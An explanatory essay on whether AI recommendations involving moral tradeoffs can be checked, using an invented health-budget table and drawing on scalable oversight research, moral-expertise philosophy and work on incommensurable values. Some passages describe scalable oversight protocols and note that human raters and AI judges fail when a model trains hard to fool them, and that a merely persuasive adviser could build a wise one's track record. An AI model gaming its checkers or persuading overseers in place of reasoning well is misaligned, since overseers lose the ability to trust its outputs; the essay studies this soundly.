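# Checking AI recommendations that turn on moral tradeoffs

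## Recommendations that have no answer key

People and public bodies now ask AI systems what they ought to do. Some of the answers are *value-laden recommendations*, meaning advice whose merit depends on how one weighs competing goods as well as on what is true. Examples include advice on whether a hospital should treat the sickest patients first, or whether a daughter should give up a job to look after her father. Such advice usually has no *answer key*, meaning a standard outside the judge's own opinion, such as a proof check or a later outcome, that settles whether an answer is right. This makes it hard to supervise, because the main methods for supervising AI assume that checking an answer takes less work than producing one.

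Suppose a health authority asks an AI system how to spend a fixed budget. The system sets out four treatment packages, each using the whole budget, and recommends one. The authority measures benefit in life-years, where one life-year is an extra year of life for one patient. It also cares how many life-years go to the patients who are worst off to begin with.

| Option | Life-years gained | For the worst-off group | For everyone else |
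|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 750 | 350 | 400 |
| D (excludes disabled patients) | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |

The figures are invented, but the task is common. Pharmac, the New Zealand agency that decides which medicines the state will pay for, receives over 100 funding applications a year. At the end of June 2026 it had 162 on its list of options for investment, which it ranks by priority, according to Pharmac's *Prioritisation activity in the June quarter* (2026). It assesses applications on four factors: health need, health benefit, suitability, and costs and savings. Need and benefit can favour different options, as they do with A and B, and the list of factors doesn't settle how much one should count against the other. Outsiders cannot compare Pharmac's weighing with their own because it keeps the ranking confidential so that it can bargain with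 suppliers.

### The generator–verifier gap

The *generator–verifier gap* is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it. Solving a hard sudoku may take a great many attempts, but 27 short checks are enough to be certain that a finished grid is correct, because each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes only has to contain every digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that a small program can check in moments by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

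The idea that an answer can be easier to check than to produce is older than AI. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to psychologists' distinction between recalling something and recognising it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can serve as a generator if one proposes candidates and tests each until something passes, so the gap between checking and producing comes down to how much searching that takes.

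How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking can also take far longer, since anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Preparation can widen the gap in favour of checking, as when an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark. *Hard2Verify* (2025) measured the gap on hard mathematics by having three models check their own solutions to open-ended problems, step by step, and comparing the results with human annotators' judgments. The models consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had produced correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved all its own steps would match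 its solve rate exactly, and the comparison was possible only because the annotators' marks served as an answer key.

AI developers train models by relying on answers being easier to check than to produce. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. This works best when scoring is easy and accurate. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability. The first is that everyone agrees what good solutions are, and the others include speed and low noise.

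*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on work that its supervisors could not easily do or judge unaided. A supervisor might have a second model criticise the first one's answer, have two models argue opposite sides, or split a long task into pieces small enough to inspect. Someone still has to give a verdict at the end, and these methods help only if that verdict is easier to reach than the original answer. The most rigorous versions also assume that the overseer knows what the task is. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. The paper leaves for future work the case where the overseer has no such description. Researchers sometimes call tasks with definite answers "crisp" and the others "fuzzy", and most of the theory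 concerns crisp tasks.

### What is missing once the facts are in

Even if the authority knew that every number in the table was exact, it would still have to decide whether gaining 200 life-years overall by choosing A over B is worth 300 fewer for the worst off. The data don't determine the answer. To confirm the recommendation, a reviewer must choose a weighting, which is the same task the AI system performed. The reviewer also saves no effort on searching for options, because all four are already known.

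Checkers are imperfect in most fields but still useful, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) estimates how useful. The paper defines a proper verifier as one that is sound (it accepts what is true), takes little effort to run compared with producing the answer, and stays reliable when a model trains hard to fool it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only in formal domains such as proof checking, program execution and games, and the substitutes used elsewhere, including human raters and AI judges, fail under enough optimization pressure. Before that point, picking the best of many candidates using scores that correlate with true quality at 0.5 brings half the improvement that a perfect verifier would. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, the figure was 50.2%.

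That calculation correlates the checker's scores with a true quality score. No such score is available for the choice between A and B, so we can't tell whether the reviewer is a good checker. A reviewer can still easily redo the sums, compare the life-year estimates with the clinical trials, or ask whether the system overlooked a fifth package. These checks are worth making, but they don't test how the system weighed the moral tradeoff.

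Sometimes a recommendation has no answer key only because nobody knows the facts yet. The trial behind option A may have overstated a drug's effect, or fewer patients may come forward than the model assumed. Time and evidence can in principle fill this kind of gap, but perhaps only after the authority has spent the money. They never fill it completely, because once the authority has funded A, nobody will observe what B would have done for the same patients.

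A different problem arises if the goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing every gain in one against a loss in the other. Even a single, fully informed official might find that no number of life-years for the general population exactly makes up for one lost to the worst off. Further drug trials would not help, because the official already knows everything that could be learned from them. Philosophers dispute how common incommensurability is and what it implies for rational choice.

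Reasonable members of the authority's board may also disagree because each has a definite rate of exchange and the rates differ. A member who counts a life-year for the worst off as worth three of anybody else's will prefer B to A, while a colleague who counts all life-years equally will prefer A to B. Evidence can narrow the dispute if it is partly about facts, and discussion may bring the two closer, but neither is guaranteed. The board could settle what to do by a vote, but that wouldn't show which member was right.

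Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws the line between curable and incurable gaps in the terms of information theory. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The reliability ceiling of a task is R = I(X;Y) / H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size, because processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks. The shortfall then splits in two:

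1 − R = δr + δu

Supplying missing information closes the resolvable gap, δr, but not the subjective gap, δu, where the missing information has no determinate value. Formal proofs have neither gap. Medical diagnosis has only the resolvable gap, since more tests can help. Majumdar classes open-ended advice among the tasks with a subjective gap.

This helps explain why larger models will not solve the problem, though it does not separate incommensurability from disagreement. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable because the user can state them. By the same reasoning, a health authority could state how much extra weight it gives a life-year for the worst off, and could then choose among the four options by arithmetic. It would have an answer key for its stated weight, and people would then argue about whether that weight was right.

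*MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing language models, assumes that moral dilemmas, unlike problems in maths and code, allow several defensible conclusions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that 52 scored the models against some reference standard, even though reasonable people may disagree and there is often no single correct answer. They still expect good evaluations to improve models' moral behaviour, reasoning that generating an answer is harder than verifying one. Where there is no single correct answer, this can be true only if some quality other than correctness is easier to check than to produce. Snoswell and colleagues propose reasonableness and consistency.

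### How far people already rely on such advice

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reduced to about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine domains, but the four largest were health, careers, relationships and personal finance, which together made up 76%. However, the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so the daughter's question about whether to give up her job may well be counted under careers.

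Many people say they follow advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The rate was 62% among people with the most severe problems and above 60% for high-stakes advice. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so the advice sessions account for much less than the full 75.6%.

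*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives further reason for caution and comes closer to a moral tradeoff. Researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some participants talked the decision over with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money.

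Governments also use AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often consults AI tools "for a second opinion" on policy (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). In Britain, the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The tools do not issue verdicts, but a caseworker's view of a claim depends on what the summary includes, and subject experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) describes an AI pilot that aims to cut "wasteful" medical procedures. Whether a procedure is wasteful depends partly on how much benefit one thinks justifies its price.

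The best-documented case concerns grants for the humanities. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). DOGE asked it to answer yes or no to whether a project related "at all to DEI", in the words of a later court ruling quoted by Techdirt (2026). A former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined the term for ChatGPT and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reported. The government then canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

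### Three aims of oversight

In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, found those cancellations unconstitutional. She held that the government had discriminated on the basis of viewpoint, and that DOGE had no lawful authority to end the grants in any case (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She could reach both conclusions without deciding which projects most deserved the money.

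An overseer of AI advice may want to screen recommendations, certify them, or only check that the decision came from someone entitled to make it. *Screening* means rejecting recommendations that fall below a standard of acceptability, without ranking those that pass. In the budget case, a screener would ask whether a health authority may exclude disabled patients at all, whatever the effect on the total. *Certifying* means establishing that a recommendation is the best available option. To certify A, a reviewer has to show that it beats B, which requires a weighting. An overseer who only wants to know whether the decision-maker was entitled to decide can often find out from statutes and records, regardless of how anyone weighs life-years.

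For screening and certifying, it matters whether the judge's verdict is a check or a *second opinion*. A check takes less effort than deliberating afresh and gives grounds for confidence beyond the judge's own opinion. A second opinion is reached by the same kind of deliberation as the judgment it reviews, with about the same effort. Two people who disagree about a finished sudoku can look at the grid, but if the AI system recommends A and the reviewer prefers B, the authority has only the two opinions to consult. A second opinion can still catch an oversight or a careless inference. But it is only as good as the judge who gives it, so it can't let a weaker judge supervise a stronger adviser, as scalable oversight requires. Using an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, doesn't by itself make the verdict a check, because although the verdict may take seconds and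 cost almost nothing, the same was true of the recommendation.

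## Philosophical arguments about checking moral advice

Philosophers since Plato have asked how someone who needs moral advice can tell whether an adviser is any good. Their arguments concern human advisers, but most depend on what the person seeking advice can observe, so they apply with little change to a health authority consulting an AI system. If the authority could recognise a good moral adviser without working out the answers itself, it could check the system with less effort than a second opinion would take.

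### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts may well exist, but that the people who need them cannot find them. He calls this the credentials problem. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, discusses the argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. To recognise an expert, one has to recognise that the advice is correct, or at least that the reasons behind it are good.
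3. Recognising correct moral advice, or good moral reasons, takes moral expertise.
4. People who need moral advice lack this expertise, and people who have it don't need the advice.
5. So nobody who needs moral advice can identify a good source of it.

The third premise sets morality apart from most other subjects. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview for Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher contrasts moral advisers with weather apps. If an app predicts rain in the next half hour, anyone can go outside and see whether it was right, without knowing any meteorology. McGrath says there is no such independent check on moral advisers. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, judges actions by their effects on welfare, while Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, has a completely different theory and reaches different answers. To decide which of them is more reliable, a layperson has to use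 their own moral judgment.

Scientists with rival theories can often still agree on what they observe. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that the closest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a particular case, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life. People usually go to a moral adviser because they are unsure how to judge such a case.

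When outsiders can't test a subject directly, they can sometimes test another subject that relies on it. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if it has neither a test whose results outsiders can judge nor a link to another subject that has one. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, since no other field seems to depend on getting moral questions right.

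Premise 4 is the weakest. Most people fall somewhere between complete moral novices and perfect judges, and Nguyen describes several ways in which one partial expert can use another. Suppose two colleagues nearly always agree once both have thought a case through, but one takes minutes and the other takes a month. In an emergency, the slower one can reasonably rely on the faster. Similarly, someone who knows they are poor at spotting racial insensitivity may trust a friend on the subject because the friend has shown good judgment about everything else. In both cases, the person did the hard thinking earlier, on other questions, and now saves effort on a new one. This assumes that an adviser who does well on the cases a person can judge will also do well on the rest. People have much more experience of how far that holds for their friends than for AI systems.

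Even if a partial expert can find a good adviser this way, other people need not accept the choice. McGrath's version of the problem is harder to answer than Cholbi's because she wants a check that people on both sides of a dispute would accept. Nguyen calls such a check a "public license" and thinks none is possible while morality is a cognitive island and people disagree about it substantially. The daughter deciding whether to leave her job may need only an adviser she has reason to trust, but a health authority has to justify its choice to patients who weigh life-years differently and would pick different advisers.

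Nguyen also warns that people whose moral judgment is bad to begin with will tend to choose bad advisers, find that the advisers agree with them, and become more confident. This can happen to someone who is neither lazy nor closed-minded. Listening to everyone equally may not solve the problem. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which it helped only if the more confident agents were also more likely to be correct.

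### What a layperson might look at instead

One could judge an adviser by what happens to the people who take the advice. Suppose several people in a close-knit town follow a neighbour's advice on how to treat their families, and their lives get better while nothing else important changes. Ordinary beliefs about how people work suggest that the advice was right, and if this happens often enough, the best explanation may be that the neighbour has moral knowledge. Observers need some moral judgment to interpret these results, but much less than they would need to give the advice themselves. McGrath allows for such evidence. She says that unrest in a society is evidence of injustice there, and she thinks that moral and empirical subjects differ here in degree and not in kind.

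Where feedback works, it is a useful check because it requires little deliberation, although it takes time. But it works best when doing the right thing also makes the person better off, and that is often not the case. The daughter may flourish after refusing to look after her father, even if the refusal was wrong. In the budget case, counting the life-years after funding option A would test the AI system's forecast but not how it weighed the moral considerations.

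People could also judge the adviser's explanations. Julia Driver suggests that people can recognise a moral expert as they recognise an art expert, by how convincing they find the explanation of a judgment. Nguyen gives the example of a friend who shares our moral intuitions but consistently explains them better than we can. Of these replies, this one is most like checking a finished sudoku, because following an explanation usually takes less effort than thinking of it. A reviewer may never have considered that some of the worst-off patients have no other treatment, but will see why this matters as soon as they read it in the AI system's explanation.

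Cholbi answers that telling good moral reasons from bad ones also takes moral expertise. Driver herself distinguishes being good at reaching correct moral judgments from acting well and from understanding the nature of morality. These abilities need not go together, just as someone may know a language's grammar perfectly and write bad poetry in it. A convincing explanation may therefore show only that the adviser is good at explaining. Cholbi also discusses particularists, who think that moral knowledge cannot be reduced to principles. Conversely, a particularist might be right every time and still be unable to give a layperson much reason for confidence.

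An explanation lets a reviewer look for invalid steps, false premises and considerations that the adviser left out, though experiments are needed to measure how well people do this in practice. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) describes a similar limit on what philosophers can offer the public. They can supply valid arguments and work out what a position implies, but people can still disagree about how much weight to give the competing considerations. A reviewer may find no fault in the steps of the case for A and still dispute how it weighs the considerations.

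The epistemologist Alvin Goldman studied the general problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice might look at how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications they have, whether they have an interest in the answer, and what their track records are like. Goldman thought the track record most promising, but that is what a layperson cannot read in morals. The others do little better:

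- Skill in argument is an imperfect sign of expertise even in climate science.
- Counting the experts on each side presupposes that one has already told the real experts from the fakes.
- Qualifications are easy to look up, but McGrath doubts that they show reliability. Singer once proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet all the conditions disagree about nearly everything.
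- Looking for a conflict of interest is cheap and worthwhile. If a drug company had paid for the AI system, the authority would have a reason for distrust, but an adviser with nothing to gain can still weigh badly.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, is more optimistic about qualifications. People who face a serious moral decision often put it off to gather information, think about similar cases and talk to others, which they would have no reason to do unless they expected their future selves to be more reliable. Moral philosophers have done the same for years, with better training and more critics, so they should be more reliable than the average person too. This is a good argument that some people are better at moral questions than others, and it doesn't require a layperson to judge whether anyone's answers are correct. But it helps little with the questions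 that divide philosophers. If they split evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong.

McGrath suggests a different kind of track record. If I have often disagreed with you and usually come to share your view after further reflection, it may be reasonable to think that you are more likely to be right about our current disagreement. An authority could test an AI system this way by having its officials deliberate carefully on a sample of past cases and counting how often they end up agreeing with the system. It could then rely on that record in new cases. But this test judges the system by the officials' own later opinions, so a merely persuasive adviser would build up the same record as a wise one. The officials would at least have to reflect without the system's help.

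Sliwa argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. On her view, it is too strong to demand an independent check on an adviser, because people have no independent check on their own moral judgment either, and the same demand would rule out trusting themselves. This seems right as an objection to anyone who trusts their own judgment completely and an adviser's not at all, but it doesn't supply a check. When the AI system recommends A and the reviewer prefers B, Sliwa's argument doesn't justify assuming that the system is wrong, or give the reviewer a way to find out whether it is.

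### Verdicts without understanding

Some philosophers think that even if the authority somehow knew its AI system was reliable, there would still be something wrong with taking the system's word. McGrath describes a man who knows the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him that it is immoral. Most people find this odd, though they would not if he turned left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to.

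Hills, in *Moral Testimony*, calls this the puzzle of pure moral testimony. Testimony is "pure" when the adviser offers better moral judgment and not just more facts. The puzzle arises only if moral knowledge exists, people can gain it by trusting others, and knowledge is always worth having. Hills holds that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so for themselves. Someone can learn from testimony that an act is wrong without understanding why, and may then be unable to defend the verdict or recognise when a similar case calls for a different one. An official who funds A only because an AI system recommended it might be unable to defend the decision to a patient who asked for the reasons.

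Optimists about moral testimony accept that understanding is valuable but deny that this is a reason to refuse advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that the value of understanding doesn't support a general rule against relying on moral testimony, even as part of a continuing inquiry. Sometimes refusing it would be worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) retells a case from Karen Jones in which Sally leaves a party thinking that one of the guests was sexist. Ted was with her all evening and noticed nothing. Jones thinks he should believe her, since she is better at noticing sexism. Sliwa adds that people sometimes have reason to doubt their own fairness, such as when they have a stake in the answer.

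Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, argue that a speaker can pass on reasons in testimony, not only a verdict. They distinguish two tasks a moral community faces: working out what is valuable and how to rank it, and acting together. A board that has to agree on a budget by Friday may need reasons its members can act on jointly, even if some members couldn't have found those reasons alone.

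The unease about the vegetarian may come less from morality than from the ordinary oddness of deferring to someone who is no better placed to know than oneself, which is how *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains it. In McGrath's example, two people are looking out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. If this explanation is right, the unease should fade once there is good reason to think the adviser is more reliable, but the credentials problem makes such a reason hard to find.

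### Does the check need a right answer?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that moral questions have right answers. Moral realists believe that they do, and that the answers don't depend on what anyone thinks. If realism is true, moral advice can in principle be checked against the right answer, but that answer is no easier to find. A realist can also accept that some goods are incommensurable, so it may be true that neither A nor B is better.

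Moral realists also have to explain why people are reluctant to recognise moral experts. If there are moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to know them, as in physics. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this reluctance as a serious difficulty for realism, though she doesn't conclude that realism is false.

Under other views of ethics, a reviewer would check something else. Individual relativists think that whether a moral claim is true depends on the speaker's own values, so the daughter could check advice by asking whether it fits what she cares about, which she may know better than any adviser does. This check fails if she cares about both her father and her career and has never settled which matters more. Cultural relativists look to a society's moral code, so a good opinion survey might provide most of what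 a reviewer needs. But a society may have no settled view on a choice like the one between A and B.

Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, something like a plan, rather than a belief about a fact. A reviewer could still check whether the plan is consistent with the authority's other plans and based on accurate information. Modern expressivists also try to make sense of moral argument and of calling moral claims true, which narrows the difference between their view and realism. McGrath argues that the better they succeed at this, the less their view can explain what is odd about moral deference.

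Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a proper procedure of reasoning would produce. One such procedure, which Gibert describes in the interview, is to ask whether one could will that everybody acted on the same principle. A reviewer would check whether the AI system had carried out the procedure correctly. McGrath describes the constructivist's procedure as working back and forth between judgments at different levels of generality. This is hard to verify one line at a time, as one would check a proof, so the reviewer would probably have to repeat the procedure.

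### What a second opinion is worth

If a right answer exists, a second opinion can be useful even though nobody can look the answer up. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each equally likely beforehand to be right, and two judges each get such questions right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. So they agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 49 cases out of 58, or about 84%.

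In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and each is then equally likely to be right. An authority that follows the first judge whenever the two disagree will be right 70% of the time overall, the same as if it had never asked the second. It does learn which cases need more work. If it asks a third independent judge of the same quality and follows the majority, it will be right about 78% of the time, but this takes three times as much deliberation as asking one judge.

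If the second judge copies the first judge in half of all cases, they agree more often, in 79% of cases, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. They agree and are right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 49% = 59.5% of all cases, so when they agree, they are right about 75% of the time (59.5/79).

| Judges | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent | 58% | 84% |
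| Each right 70% of the time, second copies half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Each right 70% of the time, second always copies | 100% | 70% |
| Each right 30% of the time, independent | 58% | 16% |

Shared mistakes have a similar effect to copying, which matters if an AI judge and an AI adviser learned from much the same material. The last row gives a numerical example of a different danger, Nguyen's echo chamber. Judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as judges who are usually right, so one cannot tell from the rate of agreement which kind one has.

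Lohmar thinks that people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. That is plausible overall, but less certain for contested questions. McGrath has argued that people have no reason to think they are less likely than their opponents to be wrong about controversial moral questions. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* disputes this for marriage equality and gender equality, arguing that their supporters can reasonably think themselves the better judges.

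A second opinion is also of limited use when it comes from a judge weaker than the adviser. Suppose the AI system is right 90% of the time, the human reviewer is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the reviewer disagrees, the system is still right about 86% of the time, so the authority should keep following it. The reviewer's objection is a reason to look again, but is not enough by itself to change the decision. The authority could only work this out if it knew both success rates, which it would normally find by marking both judges' past answers against an answer key.

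If no answer is right, the calculation doesn't apply, because no one can be "right 70% of the time". Suppose 70% of the officials the authority might consult care most about total life-years and prefer A, while the rest prefer B. Two officials picked at random from a large group will still agree 58% of the time, but the 84% figure no longer applies. Their agreement is evidence of which view is common among officials, and a survey would measure that better.

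The calculation still applies to any part of the recommendation that has a right answer, such as the arithmetic once the board has decided how much weight to give the worst off.

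## Rejecting an unacceptable recommendation and certifying the best one

Screening out bad recommendations may take a reviewer less effort than forming a second opinion. One broken rule or one better alternative is enough to reject a recommendation. To certify a recommendation as the best available, the reviewer has to compare it with every alternative, including any that nobody listed.

The number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of treatments. Certifying A against the three alternatives in the budget case takes three comparisons, but those packages come from a longer list of treatments. An authority that can fund or refuse each of 20 treatments has 2²⁰ possible packages, more than a million, although many will exceed the budget. A reviewer can reject the AI system's choice by finding one clearly better package, but failing to find one doesn't certify the choice, because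 the reviewer may never have considered the better package.

Checking every rival package is sometimes unnecessary. If a mathematician could prove that no lawful package yields more than A's 1,000 life-years, we would know that A has the highest possible total. But the proof would cover only the total, so certifying A as the best package would still require deciding how much the total matters relative to other considerations.

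A finished sudoku that breaks no rules must be correct, but a budget can satisfy every rule and still be worse than another budget that also satisfies them.

### Narrowing the choice without weights

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. B dominates C because it yields 50 more life-years for the worst off, and the two options are equal for everyone else. Anyone who cares about these measures should reject C, however they weigh one against another.

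No package dominates D, which has the highest total, but D would have the authority exclude disabled patients, which a ban on discrimination forbids. This leaves A, which has the higher total of the remaining two, and B, which does more for the worst off. Neither dominates the other, so both are *undominated*.

Dominance produces a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The economist Amartya Sen argues that moral reasoning can properly end with a partial ordering. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines an opponent of terrorism who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, he may still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. But he can be sure that either is better than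 the destruction of all of Iraq.

Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. Someone choosing between A and B who cannot rank them should call both maximal and neither optimal. Sen thinks a maximal option is good enough for a reasoned choice, and that holding out for an optimal one can be foolish. He gives the example of the donkey in the old story, which starved because it could not choose between two haystacks.

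*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used this approach to narrow the options for how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies using historical US data and recorded several outcomes for each, including total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They identified the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

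Checking for dominance requires no weights, only a list of measures, but choosing those measures is a value judgment. Adding measures generally leaves more options undominated. For example, if C were the only package to fund a rural clinic, B would no longer dominate C once the authority added rural access to the list.

An undominated option can also be very bad. Wang points out that neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake dominates the other, since only the second provides cake. Similarly, none of the four packages would dominate a fifth that yielded 1,001 life-years with only 5 for the worst off. Few people would choose it over A, which yields one fewer life-year in total but gives the worst off 95 more.

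### The small-improvement argument

Even if neither A nor B seems better, they may not be equally good. The *small-improvement argument* tests whether they are. Suppose the authority finds a way to get 10 more life-years out of A. This new package, A+, yields 1,010 life-years, with 100 for the worst off as before.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A, because it dominates A.
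3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

Premises 1 and 3 are judgments that a reader may not share. A board member who counts all life-years equally already prefers A and will reject both. But for many people who can't choose between A and B, 10 extra life-years wouldn't help them decide.

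The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of this argument about preferences to the 1950s and gives a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist may think neither is better, and may still think so if the legal career is made slightly better.

One objection is that either A or B is better, but people can't tell which. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang replies with a case in which someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. People are authorities on what tastes better to them, so ignorance seems an unlikely explanation. A health board has no such authority over which budget is morally better, so ignorance is harder to rule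 out.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison of their overall value is true. On his view, reason supports choosing either, so a person may choose the one they want. Chang objects that if wanting an option is a reason to choose it, that reason should have counted in the original comparison, and if it isn't a reason, it can't make the choice rational afterwards.

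Chang thinks the options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Two options are on a par if they differ in value but the difference favours neither. This can happen when they are very different in kind but in the same general range of value, as with two essays that deserve the same grade, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. A reviewer who accepts parity has to be careful with dominance. Suppose B and C offered very different kinds of care and were on a par in quality of care. B would then be no worse than C on any measure and better on some, but might still not be better overall.

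In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome argues that the choice is hard only because "better" is vague. He compares a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and some are borderline. Similarly, one could imagine versions of B that yield more and more life-years. The worst would definitely be worse than A and the best definitely better, but there may be no definite answer for those in the middle. Each precise way of drawing the line is a "sharpening" of "better", and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

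Broome once supported this view with a general principle about comparisons, but he now accepts a counterexample and says the principle may hold only in common cases. He also argues that vagueness explains why B seems to get gradually closer to beating A as B improves. He considers neither argument conclusive. The small-improvement argument doesn't settle the matter either, since *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Chang's main objection to Broome is that if the choice were only vague, people could reasonably settle it at random, but they don't treat a choice of career that way.

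An overseer can act without waiting for philosophers to agree. An AI system's claim that A is the best option is false if A and B are incomparable or on a par, and not definitely true if the comparison is vague. The claim could be simply true only if there is a hidden ranking, and then the reviewer could not confirm it. The views differ more over what the authority should do next. The last column of this table follows Chang's *Human in the Loop!* and covers only how the options compare, not outside considerations such as saving time.

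| How A and B compare | Is A at least as good as B? | May the authority toss a coin? |
|---|---|---|
| They are incomparable | No | Yes |
| They are on a par | No | No |
| It is vague which is better | No definite answer | Yes |
| There is a ranking, but nobody knows it | Perhaps | Yes |

Chang argues that people who face options on a par can give themselves a new reason to choose one by committing to it. She therefore wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Raz's view also gives the authority a reason to care who decides. If choosing between A and B comes down to what someone wants, the authority should make sure that it isn't just adopting the AI system's inclination.

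Building a system that recognises hard choices may be difficult. Wang argues that a system that maximises a weighted score can't identify any choice as hard, because it treats every pair of options as either ranked or tied. Listing the undominated options doesn't help, since the list can include easy choices as well as hard ones. A chatbot can call a choice hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what people would say. He suggests giving a system several permissible sets of weights. If every set favours the same option, the system recommends it, and if they conflict, it reports a hard choice. He has not tested the idea, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are permissible.

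A reviewer can already use the small-improvement argument to test an AI system's consistency. If the system answers that A and B are equally good but that A+, a slightly improved A, is not better than B, at least one of its answers is wrong. The reviewer only has to ask two questions and doesn't need a view about how much the worst off should count. However, a system can pass the test and still weigh moral considerations badly.

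### How cheap screening is in practice

Comparing B with C takes only a glance at the table, but applying a moral constraint such as the ban on discrimination can take much more work.

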